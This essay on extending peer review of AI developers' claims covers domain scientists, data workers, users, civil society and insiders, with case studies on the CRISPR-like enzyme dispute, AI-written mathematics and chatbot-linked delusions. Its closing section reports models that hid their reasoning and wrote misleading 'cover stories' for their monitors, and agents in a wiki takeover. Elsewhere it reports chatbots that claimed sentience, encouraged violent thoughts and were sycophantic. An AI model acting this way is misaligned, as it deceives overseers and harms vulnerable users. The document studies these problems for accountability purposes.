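In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how AIDS activists challenged the design of American drug trials. In the late 1980s, trials of AIDS drugs often barred participants from taking other medicines and excluded patients with complicated medical histories. Activists, many of whom had HIV themselves, argued that desperate patients would take other medicines anyway and hide it. They also thought that results from such selected patients would be a poor guide to treating everyone else. Some biostatisticians came to agree with them, and activists won seats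 on committees that oversaw government-funded trials.

This was possible because the activists had taught themselves the relevant science and had leverage over the researchers. Collins and Evans think researchers let them into the core discussions only after they had learned the language of the science. Their leverage came from the fact that a drug trial needs volunteers who will follow the rules, whereas the scientists in Cumbria could carry on without taking the farmers' advice. Collins and Evans also mention the possible complaint that the activists got in only by adopting the scientists' manner and perhaps their opinions. If so, that would have made them easier to listen to but less useful as critics in Longino's sense.

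### Objections to a wide membership

**Some members cannot judge technical evidence.** In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a speeding train into a flask for carrying spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that if this didn't convince them, nothing would. Specialists noticed, as most viewers could not, that the board had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon and removed the track beyond the point of impact. Either might have made the crash more damaging if left in place. Collins and Evans conclude that in such cases fewer people should judge the result. A developer could mislead an audience in much the same way by showing its model refusing a few dangerous requests that the developer had picked.

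However, the viewers had no briefing and nobody to question, so the crash is weak evidence about what a well-supported panel could do. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) cites research suggesting that people without specialist training often quickly learn enough to contribute meaningfully. It also advises against asking experts questions that their work doesn't equip them to answer. A machine learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods they use every day, but may have little basis for listing the steps to human-level AI. The same rule applies to lay members. A user can report what a chatbot said and how they responded, but should not have the deciding vote on the statistics.

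**Organised interests may take over.** In the United States, industry and individual customers lobbied so hard for a useless battery additive, AD-X2, that the director of the National Bureau of Standards lost his job. He got it back after scientists protested. Collins and Evans also mention energy conferences in the Netherlands and Austria that pro-nuclear groups dominated so thoroughly that the public stayed away. Funtowicz and Ravetz foresaw that some participants would treat scientists as paid advocates or ignore any evidence against their case. But they argued that science has always included such people, and that a shared commitment to integrity has maintained the quality of the work.

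That reply doesn't help much with a temporary panel whose members may never meet again. It would be better to have members declare their interests and to keep their two roles apart. An industry representative can argue for a lenient threshold, but that shouldn't give them any authority to decide whether the model has crossed it.

**The consultation may be for show.** Cremer and Whittlestone distinguish real participation from exercises that use the public to legitimise a technology already decided on. Even sincere consultations can reach very few citizens, as Guimarães Pereira and Saltelli found with the European Commission's official ones. In the American dispute over 2,4,5-T, opponents refused to attend a second conference because they felt that the first had co-opted them.

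This danger is greatest when organisers invite people only for practical reasons. An organiser who wants their names on the report doesn't particularly need their advice. People should therefore ask what they could change before they agree to join. If they can't alter the question, the choice of evidence or the conclusion, they were probably invited only for their names.

**Wide membership takes money and time.** Funtowicz and Ravetz acknowledged that extended peer communities usually had little training and no regular funding, so volunteers bear much of the burden. Collins and Evans warn that sending technical decisions to the widest possible public risks paralysis. Leaving people out can also waste time, as it did in the bentonite trial, but that doesn't justify a large panel for every claim. Wide membership is easier to justify when people dispute what the question should be, or when people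 without credentials have the missing knowledge.

### Choosing members for two claims

Suppose a developer makes two claims about the same chatbot. The first is that the released model gives a person without laboratory training no significant help in making a biological weapon. The second is that using the chatbot every day for several months does not leave people lonelier or more distressed. The table lists a reasonable group of reviewers for each claim.

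| Ground for inclusion | Help with biological weapons | Emotional harm to users |
|---|---|---|
| They know something relevant | Microbiologists with recent laboratory experience, someone who teaches beginners, a biosecurity specialist, and testers who are good at getting past safeguards | Clinical psychologists, a statistician who studies health over time, current and former heavy users, relatives, and crisis-line staff |
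| They bear the consequences | A public health authority and a few members of the public | Users, including people who value the chatbot, and a group that speaks for teenagers |
| They make the result more trusted | A respected scientist with no ties to the developer | A mental health charity that takes no money from the developer |

The lists differ mainly because different people have the relevant knowledge. Few people know which steps in producing a pathogen defeat a beginner, and some of that knowledge is tacit, so a laboratory teacher may be as useful as a famous virologist. Ordinary users could chat with the model for years and learn nothing about this. For emotional harm, however, users' experience is a large part of the evidence. Collins and Evans similarly distinguish esoteric sciences, where a small group can judge the work, from technologies for mass use such as cars and computers,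 where users' knowledge is part of the technology.

The risks also differ in whom they affect. Almost anyone could die in an epidemic, so no group has an especially strong claim to a seat, and a public body can reasonably represent everyone. Its members and the lay members should help decide how much extra risk is acceptable, which they can do without seeing the dangerous details. Emotional harm affects people whom the organiser can identify and invite, and they may disagree about what counts as harm. A psychologist might see dependence where a housebound user sees companionship. More research on the effects of chatbots would not settle that disagreement, so users should help define harm before anyone measures it.

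Both panels would also benefit from an insider who knows how the developer's filters and records work in practice. People who volunteer for the second panel to discuss a chatbot's emotional effects are likely to have had unusually good or bad experiences, so the organiser should also survey a random sample of users, using the panel members' accounts to decide what to ask.

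## Recruiting scientists from the fields a claim touches

A panel reviewing claims about AI and biological weapons needs microbiologists as well as machine learning specialists. A machine learning specialist can tell whether someone ran a test properly and whether its questions had leaked into the training data, but it usually takes a microbiologist to judge whether a result is new, whether a test resembles real practice, and whether an error matters.

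### What people in the field can check

Novelty is hard for outsiders to judge because much of what a field knows is not in print. Anyone, including a model, can search the published papers, but working scientists also know what colleagues have presented at conferences and what a rival group is writing up. A mathematician may see that a "new" theorem follows in a few lines from an old one in different notation.

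Tests can also look more realistic than they are. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports Anthropic's criticism that the usual knowledge tests measure factual recall but not practical research skill. A clinician might notice that a medical test gives the model a tidy summary of each case, when real patients forget symptoms and contradict themselves. A security researcher might notice that a model broke into a practice network whose defences were switched off.

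A machine learning specialist can count errors, but counting gives every error equal weight. Anthropic points out that taking coordinates from the wrong version of a genome, or treating a partial genome as complete, can invalidate a biological result. Someone outside biology might see either as a minor labelling mistake.

Expert judgement has limits as a standard, however. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* argues that models could do the most good on unsolved problems, where no expert knows the answer. Its example is the drug metformin, whose primary target is still uncertain after thirty years. One alternative is to grade models against experimental results, as the CASP contest does by comparing predicted protein shapes with unpublished measurements. Even then, scientists from the field must do the experiments and interpret the results.

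### The CRISPR-like enzyme dispute

The dispute began on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A partner gene and a long run of evenly spaced DNA repeats sit beside the enzyme's gene. This layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

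*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to read. ART turned up in a side investigation, when an agent reading raw DNA wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs. They had not shown that the enzyme was active, and nobody knew what the system did.

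Biologists disagreed about how important the finding was. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer who had reviewed the preprint (a paper posted before peer review), called it "genuinely intriguing". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by another biologist, who argued that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes when someone works out what the cluster does. The bioengineer Seth Shipman told the New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026).

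Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had come across the enzymes in 2022. His team nicknamed them "jumbotrons" and studied them for four years without publishing, regularly using Claude during that time to write code and draft manuscripts. "It is essentially the same finding," Mestre told CNN, as quoted in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). In an Anadolu Agency interview carried in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he said the overlap went beyond similar protein families to the same genes in the same viruses. He also said Claude had been able to reach parts of his research environment, including project files on Google Drive and messages on Slack.

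Mestre said he could not tell whether his data had contributed to the result, and he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more plausible that people had guided the search to a greater extent than "autonomous" implies. He told Anadolu that the prompt covered a narrow problem and that experts had prepared the dataset in advance. He would have called the result AI-assisted science even if Claude had not drawn on his work.

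Anthropic replied that it knew of no previously published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The first point is consistent with Mestre's account, since his team had published nothing. The other two address his worry directly, but outsiders couldn't check them.

| Disputed question | What outsiders had | What would help settle it |
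|---|---|---|
| Did both teams find the same system? | Anthropic's preprint and Mestre's description of his own work | A neutral biologist's comparison of the preprint with Mestre's dated drafts |
| Did the Copenhagen material enter Claude's training? | Anthropic's denial | Training data, and records of what Anthropic kept from the team's accounts |
| Did the agents come across that material during the search? | Anthropic's account of the search | Complete logs of what the agents opened and looked up |
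| How far did people steer the work? | Anthropic's summary of its method | The exact prompts, any earlier attempts, and the logs of the later analysis |

Only the first of these questions could be settled without Anthropic's records, though the company's technical report helps with the last. According to Bot Mutiny, the report describes a search "without human intervention", followed by a phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". The word "autonomous" therefore seems fair for the 21.5-hour search but too strong for the whole project.

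Mestre's claim to have seen the system first is plausible, especially given Shipman's remark. The evidence that his data reached the model is much weaker. The repeats are in public DNA databases, so two groups could easily find them independently. Checking for a leak would take a biologist who knows which gene names, nicknames and unusual phrases could only have come from Copenhagen, working with a machine learning specialist who knows how to look for them in the training data.

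### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mathematicians outside the company could not use the model, but they hardly needed it to check the results. Anyone who follows every step of a proof can see that the conclusion holds, whoever or whatever wrote it. A biologist reading the ART preprint, by contrast, has to trust that the experiments went as described.

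OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error a day after releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A plus in place of a minus can be harmless, or it can reverse an inequality that the rest of the argument needs, and only someone who understands the argument can tell which. The withdrawals were less than half a per cent of the collection, but nobody reads 722 papers in a day, so that figure is a poor guide to how many errors the collection contained.

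About 45 per cent of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the formal-proof blog Xena Project. The author, human or machine, writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The program rejects a proof if a sign error breaks the argument. For these papers, mathematicians no longer had to check the proof line by line.

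They still had to check that the formal statement matched the intended problem. A proof-checking program will accept a flawless proof of the wrong theorem, for example if one definition in the code is narrower than the usual one. The program also does not show whether the result was already known under another name, or whether it matters. Someone in the field has to judge these things, but doing so takes far less time than checking a long proof.

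Roughly 400 manuscripts had no such code. If one mathematician took a week to check each, checking them all would take about eight years.

The manuscripts are much weaker evidence about the model than about mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. On those figures, it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent. But mathematicians could not confirm the number of problems or prompts by reading the successful papers. They would need OpenAI's logs, including those of the failures, just as reviewers would need Anthropic's logs to judge Claude's autonomy.

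### Testing whether a model helps with dangerous biology

For biological weapons, reviewers want to know what a person could do with a model's help, and even an impressive answer from the model is only indirect evidence of that. Virologists helped to write the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions matched to their specialisms, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent. This result might suggest that a beginner with a chatbot could outperform a specialist in the laboratory.

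*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

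That result is only partly reassuring about the models of mid-2025. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The models tested are also well over a year old, and much stronger ones have come out since.

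The trial is still a good example of what domain scientists, especially laboratory teachers, can add. People who knew only about AI might have stopped at the question-and-answer test and overestimated the danger.

### What domain scientists need in order to help

Scientists recruited as reviewers need access to what they are judging. Mathematicians had the proofs. In an earlier project, Anthropic had Claude design small proteins that latch onto a target, and two outside firms made and tested them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. A laboratory doesn't need to see the model to establish whether a protein binds. When the claim is about the model itself, such as how independently it worked, reviewers also need its prompts and logs.

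Reviewers also need time, and developers can now produce results much faster than specialists can read them. A developer that wants a serious review could release its results in batches, or begin with the few it considers most important and supply checkable code for the rest. It could also show reviewers the results before announcing them. Mestre's objection might then have reached Anthropic as a private comment on a draft, if Anthropic had asked someone who knew of the Copenhagen work.

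Reviewers should not depend on the developer for money, but even unpaid reviewers can mislead readers if the developer chooses whom to quote. Anthropic's announcement included Zhang's favourable comment, while the sceptics' views appeared in a newspaper. Zhang may well be right, but readers would learn more from his opinion if someone other than Anthropic had picked the reviewers.

Finally, domain scientists need to know enough about AI to interpret what a model produces. Models' accounts of their own reasoning are not always accurate, so the agent's remark about seeing the repeats "by eye" is weak evidence of how it found them, but a biologist might take it literally. A biologist might also read too much into a single poor answer. Few people know both fields well, so pairing a domain scientist with a machine learning specialist is more practical than waiting for someone who does, as long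 as the two examine the same material together and the scientist can ask for further tests.

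## Bringing in workers, users and civil society groups

Outsiders who aren't scientists may also know things that a developer's staff have missed. The contractors who rate a model's answers know how carefully they did it, and a heavy user may have months of saved conversations. Such people can supply evidence for a review or check whether the evidence supports a claim. Many projects instead ask them what they want from AI. Their preferences matter in deciding what to measure or how much risk to accept, but collecting preferences is not peer review, because a vote that a chatbot should be impartial doesn't show whether it is.

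### Data labellers and content moderators

Developers rely on many contractors, usually hired through outsourcing firms, to label training data and compare a model's answers. When a developer says it trained its model on expert human feedback, these workers can often check the claim because it describes their work.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports, from internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, that outsourcing firms dismissed several contractors for using AI to produce feedback that was supposed to be human. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said that its contracts prohibit this and that it removes anyone it catches. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the feedback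 was AI-generated or insincere. The firms' dismissal records would give a minimum figure, since they would omit anyone who was not caught.

A survey can show whether problems extend beyond a few people. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the American communications union CWA and the non-profit TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of the 69 per cent who had target times for their tasks, more than half said the times were often too short to do the work accurately. According to the summary, 87 per cent regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. In the breakdown, 46 per cent said this happened at least several times a week, 37 per cent said at least once a month, and 13 per cent said never. The summary therefore seems to count everyone who didn't answer "never" as regularly receiving such tasks. The union recruited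 people through social media and worker networks, so workers with grievances may have been more likely to respond.

The interviews may be more useful to a reviewer than the percentages. A former worker for the AI training platform Outlier described two-hour tasks in which people tried to make a model misbehave. Those who didn't succeed in time weren't paid. A developer might cite thousands of hours of such testing as evidence that its safeguards are strong. A reviewer who knew the pay rule would suspect that testers had stuck to quick, familiar tricks, and would ask to see what they tried.

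Raters are less reliable on subjects they haven't studied. One told CWA that a model had made a "completely false" recommendation of ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. Yet a 2013 guideline from the American Academy of Neurology rated ginkgo extract as probably helpful for the condition. The rater had good reason to flag the answer, since a patient might delay seeing a doctor, but a neurologist should have judged whether it was wrong. According to CWA, Google used to tell raters to pass specialised answers on to someone with more knowledge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to judge the parts they understood.

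In the Data Workers' Inquiry, workers also choose what to investigate. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues) describes how 25 data workers from ten countries studied their own workplaces between 2023 and 2025. The organisers asked each to work 50 to 70 hours over two or three months and paid €35 an hour, roughly what an entry-level academic researcher earns in Germany. They taught the workers research methods and gave each an adviser. The workers then interviewed or surveyed their colleagues and produced 21 pieces, including reports, comics and podcasts.

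These workers supplied evidence and decided what counted as a problem. Most of the pieces deal with pay, insecurity and psychological harm, so they are better for testing a company's claims about its supply chain than its claims about a model. But the Data Workers' Inquiry has also published a comic by workers in France who posed as chatbots for Scale AI, which bears on whether a product is as automated as it looks, and a film about poorly trained annotators in Syria, which bears on the quality of the labels. The organisers recruited only people already involved in organising, and they openly describe the project as political. Reviewers should treat its findings, like a developer's own tests, as evidence from an interested party.

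The results so far have been mostly political too. Three content moderators at Telus Digital in Germany turned the demands in their podcast into a letter, which Miceli read at a European Parliament hearing. Botlhokwa Ranta, who had moderated content in Kenya, helped set up a fund that got 11 stranded migrant workers home. In late November 2026 more than a hundred people attended the online launch of Data Workers United, a network that plans a global congress for autumn 2027, according to *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (2026).

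Networks like this can also assemble facts that no single worker knows. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) uses workers' first-hand knowledge to show that 43 of 55 African countries have at least one outsourcing centre for content moderation or data labelling.

### Employees whose workplaces adopt AI

Employees can see problems that a vendor's tests miss. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, told CWA that since the introduction of AI tools, writers seemed to spend a quarter of their day answering clients' complaints about errors. They had to search through old versions of a document to prove that the tool had made the mistake. A vendor that measured only how fast the tool produced a draft would miss this time. Kirk also said that managers were cutting the style rules from 400 to about 200. Having fewer rules could make the tool's output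 look more compliant even if the tool had not improved.

One writer's estimate is weak evidence about the average workplace, but a reviewer can use it to decide which records to request. The employer, rather than the AI developer, usually has those records.

In Germany this kind of knowledge can reach a review through a works council, an elected body that represents staff. Workers have set up councils at TikTok and at the outsourcing firms Majorel and Telus. When a council has to assess an AI system, German law treats an outside expert as necessary, so the employer generally has to pay for one. The expert can then investigate the causes of failures that workers have seen in practice.

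In the United States, union contracts can help bring workers into these reviews. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* reports a survey of union members about their experience with contract terms covering these tools. But only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and a non-union worker who doubts an employer's new system may have nobody safe to tell.

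### Audits by users

Research summarised in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) found that ordinary users notice failures that experts overlook, particularly those that appear only in certain contexts. Turning what they notice into something others can check is difficult. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a tool for doing this with AI-generated images. A user who suspects, for example, that a model draws nurses only as women can compare the images it produces for different requests. The user then files a structured report, which other people discuss and try to verify.

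Having users check a claim about the system and then check one another's findings comes closest to ordinary peer review. In a three-week study, users found subtle failures that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Industry practitioners considered the users' reports actionable and were interested in using them in their own evaluations, but this interest does not mean they would fix the models.

User audits are much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* points out that no fixed group could cover everything someone might type into a generative model, and that auditors have the unpleasant job of inventing harmful requests.

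### Donated conversations and reports of harm

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found that the leading developers it examined shared no information about usage trends. Users can partly fill this gap by donating their own conversations. EU law gives people a right to the personal data that a company holds about them, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used that right to collect 300 people's ChatGPT histories. The files record which model wrote each reply, so a reviewer can link a problem to a particular version. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses a larger collection of 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria.

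*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined a much smaller group in greater depth. Nineteen people who had experienced psychological harm, or their relatives, donated logs containing 391,562 messages. The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, devised 28 labels, such as one for a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They used a language model to apply the labels, then checked a sample of 560 messages by hand. The model's labels matched the researchers' only moderately well, about as well as the researchers' labels matched each other. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in about a third of cases.

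These percentages apply only to those 19 people. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the study cannot show how often chatbots behave this way with other users. Still, if a company said that its chatbot never claims to be conscious, one authentic conversation would prove it wrong. To check a claim that this happens rarely, reviewers would need a random sample of all users, which in practice only the company could draw.

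Many people have no logs, or don't want to share them, but can still describe what happened. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, collected such accounts through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan et al., 2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from the people affected and 90 from people close to them. Pairs of clinically experienced raters judged that 102 described delusions, and that in 50 of those the chatbot had affirmed the beliefs. Four reports described a suicide.

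Morrin and colleagues call this "preliminary signal detection" and do not claim to have shown that chatbots caused the harm. Nobody verified the accounts, which came from people who had sought out somewhere to report harm. The most common theme among the delusions was that the AI was conscious. That may partly reflect the form, which included a direct question to relatives about whether the person had said this.

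The accounts did, however, reveal a pattern that could be investigated. Where people gave a date, the harm had mostly begun between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic (too eager to agree with users), and it also let ChatGPT draw on past conversations. Chatbot use was also growing, which could explain the pattern by itself. OpenAI could test these explanations far better than Morrin and colleagues by comparing signs of distress before and after each change, adjusting for the number of users.

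Evidence from users is also beginning to affect how researchers test models. *DelusionEval* (2026), which tests for chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, argues for using data that resembles vulnerable people's long conversations, which general collections of chat logs do not capture.

### Civil society groups

The Human Line Project found people for the research, which would have been hard for either research team to do alone. It also gave some of the logs to Moore and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent. A reviewer should not count them as two separate confirmations.

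Other groups investigate companies directly. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) examines the terms on which technology companies buy data work. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Microsoft for data on public use of its Copilot assistant, according to Harrington and Vermeulen. An organisation can pursue a company for years, which few individual users could do. But it also chooses its targets, and if it investigates only the worst cases, its findings are evidence that those cases exist but a poor guide to how common they are.

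Lawsuits can get further into a company's records, because a court can order the company to produce documents that it would never give a volunteer. Moore and colleagues report that the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations that included dependency, delusions and suicide. The following month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards. A plaintiff's allegations are not findings, however. Cases also take years, and a settlement may keep the documents from everyone else.

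Some groups get seats on official bodies. The EU's AI Act, for example, provides for an advisory forum that includes civil society, industry and academics. A seat doesn't by itself give a group access to a model or to a developer's internal tests. Broad participation doesn't guarantee equal influence either. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the companies that make the models also had their own workshops with the drafters.

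### Asking the public what it wants

The best-known attempt to involve the public in a developer's decisions is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. The two organisations asked roughly 1,000 American adults what the principles should be. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. Staff then removed duplicates, combined similar ideas and turned the popular statements into principles.

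The resulting constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own, and put more emphasis on impartiality and the needs of disabled people. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias across nine social categories. In 2024 Anthropic added one of the project's principles, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff.

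The thousand participants in this project expressed preferences. The factual finding about bias came from the researchers' tests, and nobody asked the participants to check it.

Meta's Community Forum, a deliberative poll run in October 2023 with help from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, gave 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States more time and information. They read briefing materials, discussed in small online groups how chatbots should behave, and questioned experts. The organisers surveyed them before and after. The process still produced preferences, although deliberation can make them better informed.

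Preferences can, however, point reviewers to facts they can check. Participants generally accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its replies, provided that users knew. Reviewers can check whether users do know. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that a person who works with real ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI sends to contractors for rating said no when asked whether users realise that people read them. That is one person's impression, and a survey of users could test it cheaply.

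### Participation without power

Critics argue that much of what companies call participation is consultation in which the company keeps the information to itself and makes the decisions. Mona Sloane and colleagues called this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022). They point out that people already take part in machine learning as workers, often without recognition or fair pay, and that a brief consultation does not change this. Abeba Birhane and colleagues, in *Power to the People?* (2022), warn against confusing participation with consultation or inclusion. They want communities to gain knowledge and power from taking part, which a one-off exchange would not give them.

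Both public exercises are open to this criticism. Anthropic and Meta decided what to ask, and neither had to act on the answers. Participants also could not see the internal evidence that might have changed their minds.

One reply is that a limited consultation can still be worthwhile. Anthropic's consultation produced a measurably less biased experimental model and one lasting principle, and a sample of 1,000 Americans has no obvious right to control a product that people use worldwide. This reply is reasonable as long as the company describes the exercise accurately, but the criticism becomes serious if the company later cites it as evidence of outside oversight.

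Another reply is that people who supply evidence need less formal power, because the evidence counts regardless of what anyone thinks of them. A donated log that contradicts a safety claim undermines it equally whether it comes from a professor or a lorry driver. But a company can ignore good evidence, as the scientists in Cumbria ignored the farmers' warning about fences. Ignoring it is harder when the people who have the evidence can publish it and the company has agreed to respond.

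Miceli and colleagues offer the Data Workers' Inquiry as a practical alternative, in which workers choose the question and own what they produce. Based on the hours and rate they give, fees for all 25 workers would have come to about €44,000 to €61,000, plus the costs of advisers, production and legal help. A large developer could easily afford that, but the money should reach participants through someone independent of the developer.

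### Working rules for a review

Organisers should pay lay reviewers at the same rate as comparable professional reviewers, for reading and preparation as well as meetings, and the fee should not depend on what the reviewers find. Organisers should also ask how each person wants to be paid, because a lump sum could interfere with some people's benefits. A quarter of the workers in CWA's survey relied on public assistance.

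Briefing materials should state the exact claim, the evidence for and against it, and which evidence the developer has withheld. The developer can correct factual errors in the materials but should not write them. Participants also need access to someone independent of the developer who can answer questions, and enough time to request information missing from the materials. Organisers should tell participants at the start whether they are supplying evidence, checking a claim or giving an opinion, and what will happen to their contribution.

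The protection people need depends on the evidence they bring. Many data workers have signed non-disclosure agreements, so a lawyer should review their evidence before anyone publishes it. The moderators at Telus used pseudonyms and distorted voices, and recorded in German because their accents in English might have identified them. Miceli and colleagues also hired a trauma therapist after Ranta found it distressing to revisit accounts of sexual violence. Removing the donor's name from a donated conversation is not enough, since the text may identify other people who never agreed to take part.

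Anonymity makes evidence harder to verify. Morrin and colleagues received no contact details, so they could not ask anyone follow-up questions. A trusted intermediary could keep the identities and check dates, documents or original files without passing on the names. Journalists had already corroborated some events in Moore and colleagues' logs in roughly this way.

Finally, the developer should have to reply to each main finding. It could do so in writing within, say, 30 days, by accepting the finding, disputing it with evidence, or explaining why it won't respond. Similar reports can share one reply, and the organisers should publish the replies alongside the findings. For the 185 harm reports, a useful reply from OpenAI would include what its own records show about the months after April 2025.

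## Hearing from people inside the laboratories

A reviewer who asks a developer for its records has to know which records exist. The developer's staff usually know, and they also remember meetings and mistakes that nobody wrote down. But they can lose their jobs for talking, and some have reasons to make the company look better or worse than it is.

### What insiders know

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders mostly test a model shortly before its release, but many risks depend on the procedures, controls and norms around it. For example, risks can depend on whether a company's monitors cover every place where it runs the model, which the people who handle the alerts would know.

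Staff also know which experiments the company abandoned. Suppose a team tries six tests for deception and publishes the only one that gave a reassuring result. A reviewer who repeats that test will get the same answer, and only someone from the team could suggest asking about the other five. The team may have dropped them for a good reason, such as faulty code, so the reviewer also needs to know why.

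Staff may also learn of near misses well before outsiders. Researchers who investigated the German wiki takeover suggest that OpenAI found out by June 2026 and cut off its agents' access. If so, whoever cut off the access could have told a reviewer that day. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked when the company learned that the agents might have used other sites too, and why it had not disclosed the incidents.

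Insiders can also compare a written policy with what people actually do. Improve the News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers Allege NDAs Prevent Airing of Safety Concerns* mentions reports that OpenAI rushed its safety screening to meet a May 2024 release date. An outsider with the policy and the test results might not have been able to tell how hurried the work was.

### Disagreement about unreleased models

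A developer's risk report normally gives the company's conclusion, which individual employees may not share. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely.

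According to these sources, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

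OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Neither company denied that its staff had these doubts.

"Many" is imprecise, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. An outside organisation could survey staff anonymously to find out how widespread the doubts are. The claim about hidden reasoning needs a different check because it concerns the models. An evaluator with the models' full reasoning records and logs of their actions could look for mismatches between the two without knowing who had spoken to Axios.

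### What weakens their testimony

Many employees own shares in the company they would be criticising, so a reviewer should be a little wary of their reassurances and give extra weight to criticism that could cost them money. Loyalty can have a similar effect. Someone who joined a company because it seemed more careful than its rivals may play down a fault for fear of helping those rivals.

Other insiders have a grievance. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern in which executives lose interest in a safety or ethics team, commercial incentives take over and the company gradually cuts the team's funding. Some members then go to a reporter or sign an open letter. They may well be angry, which is a reason to check their account. But anger is a poor reason to ignore it, because they know more than almost anyone else about what happened to the team.

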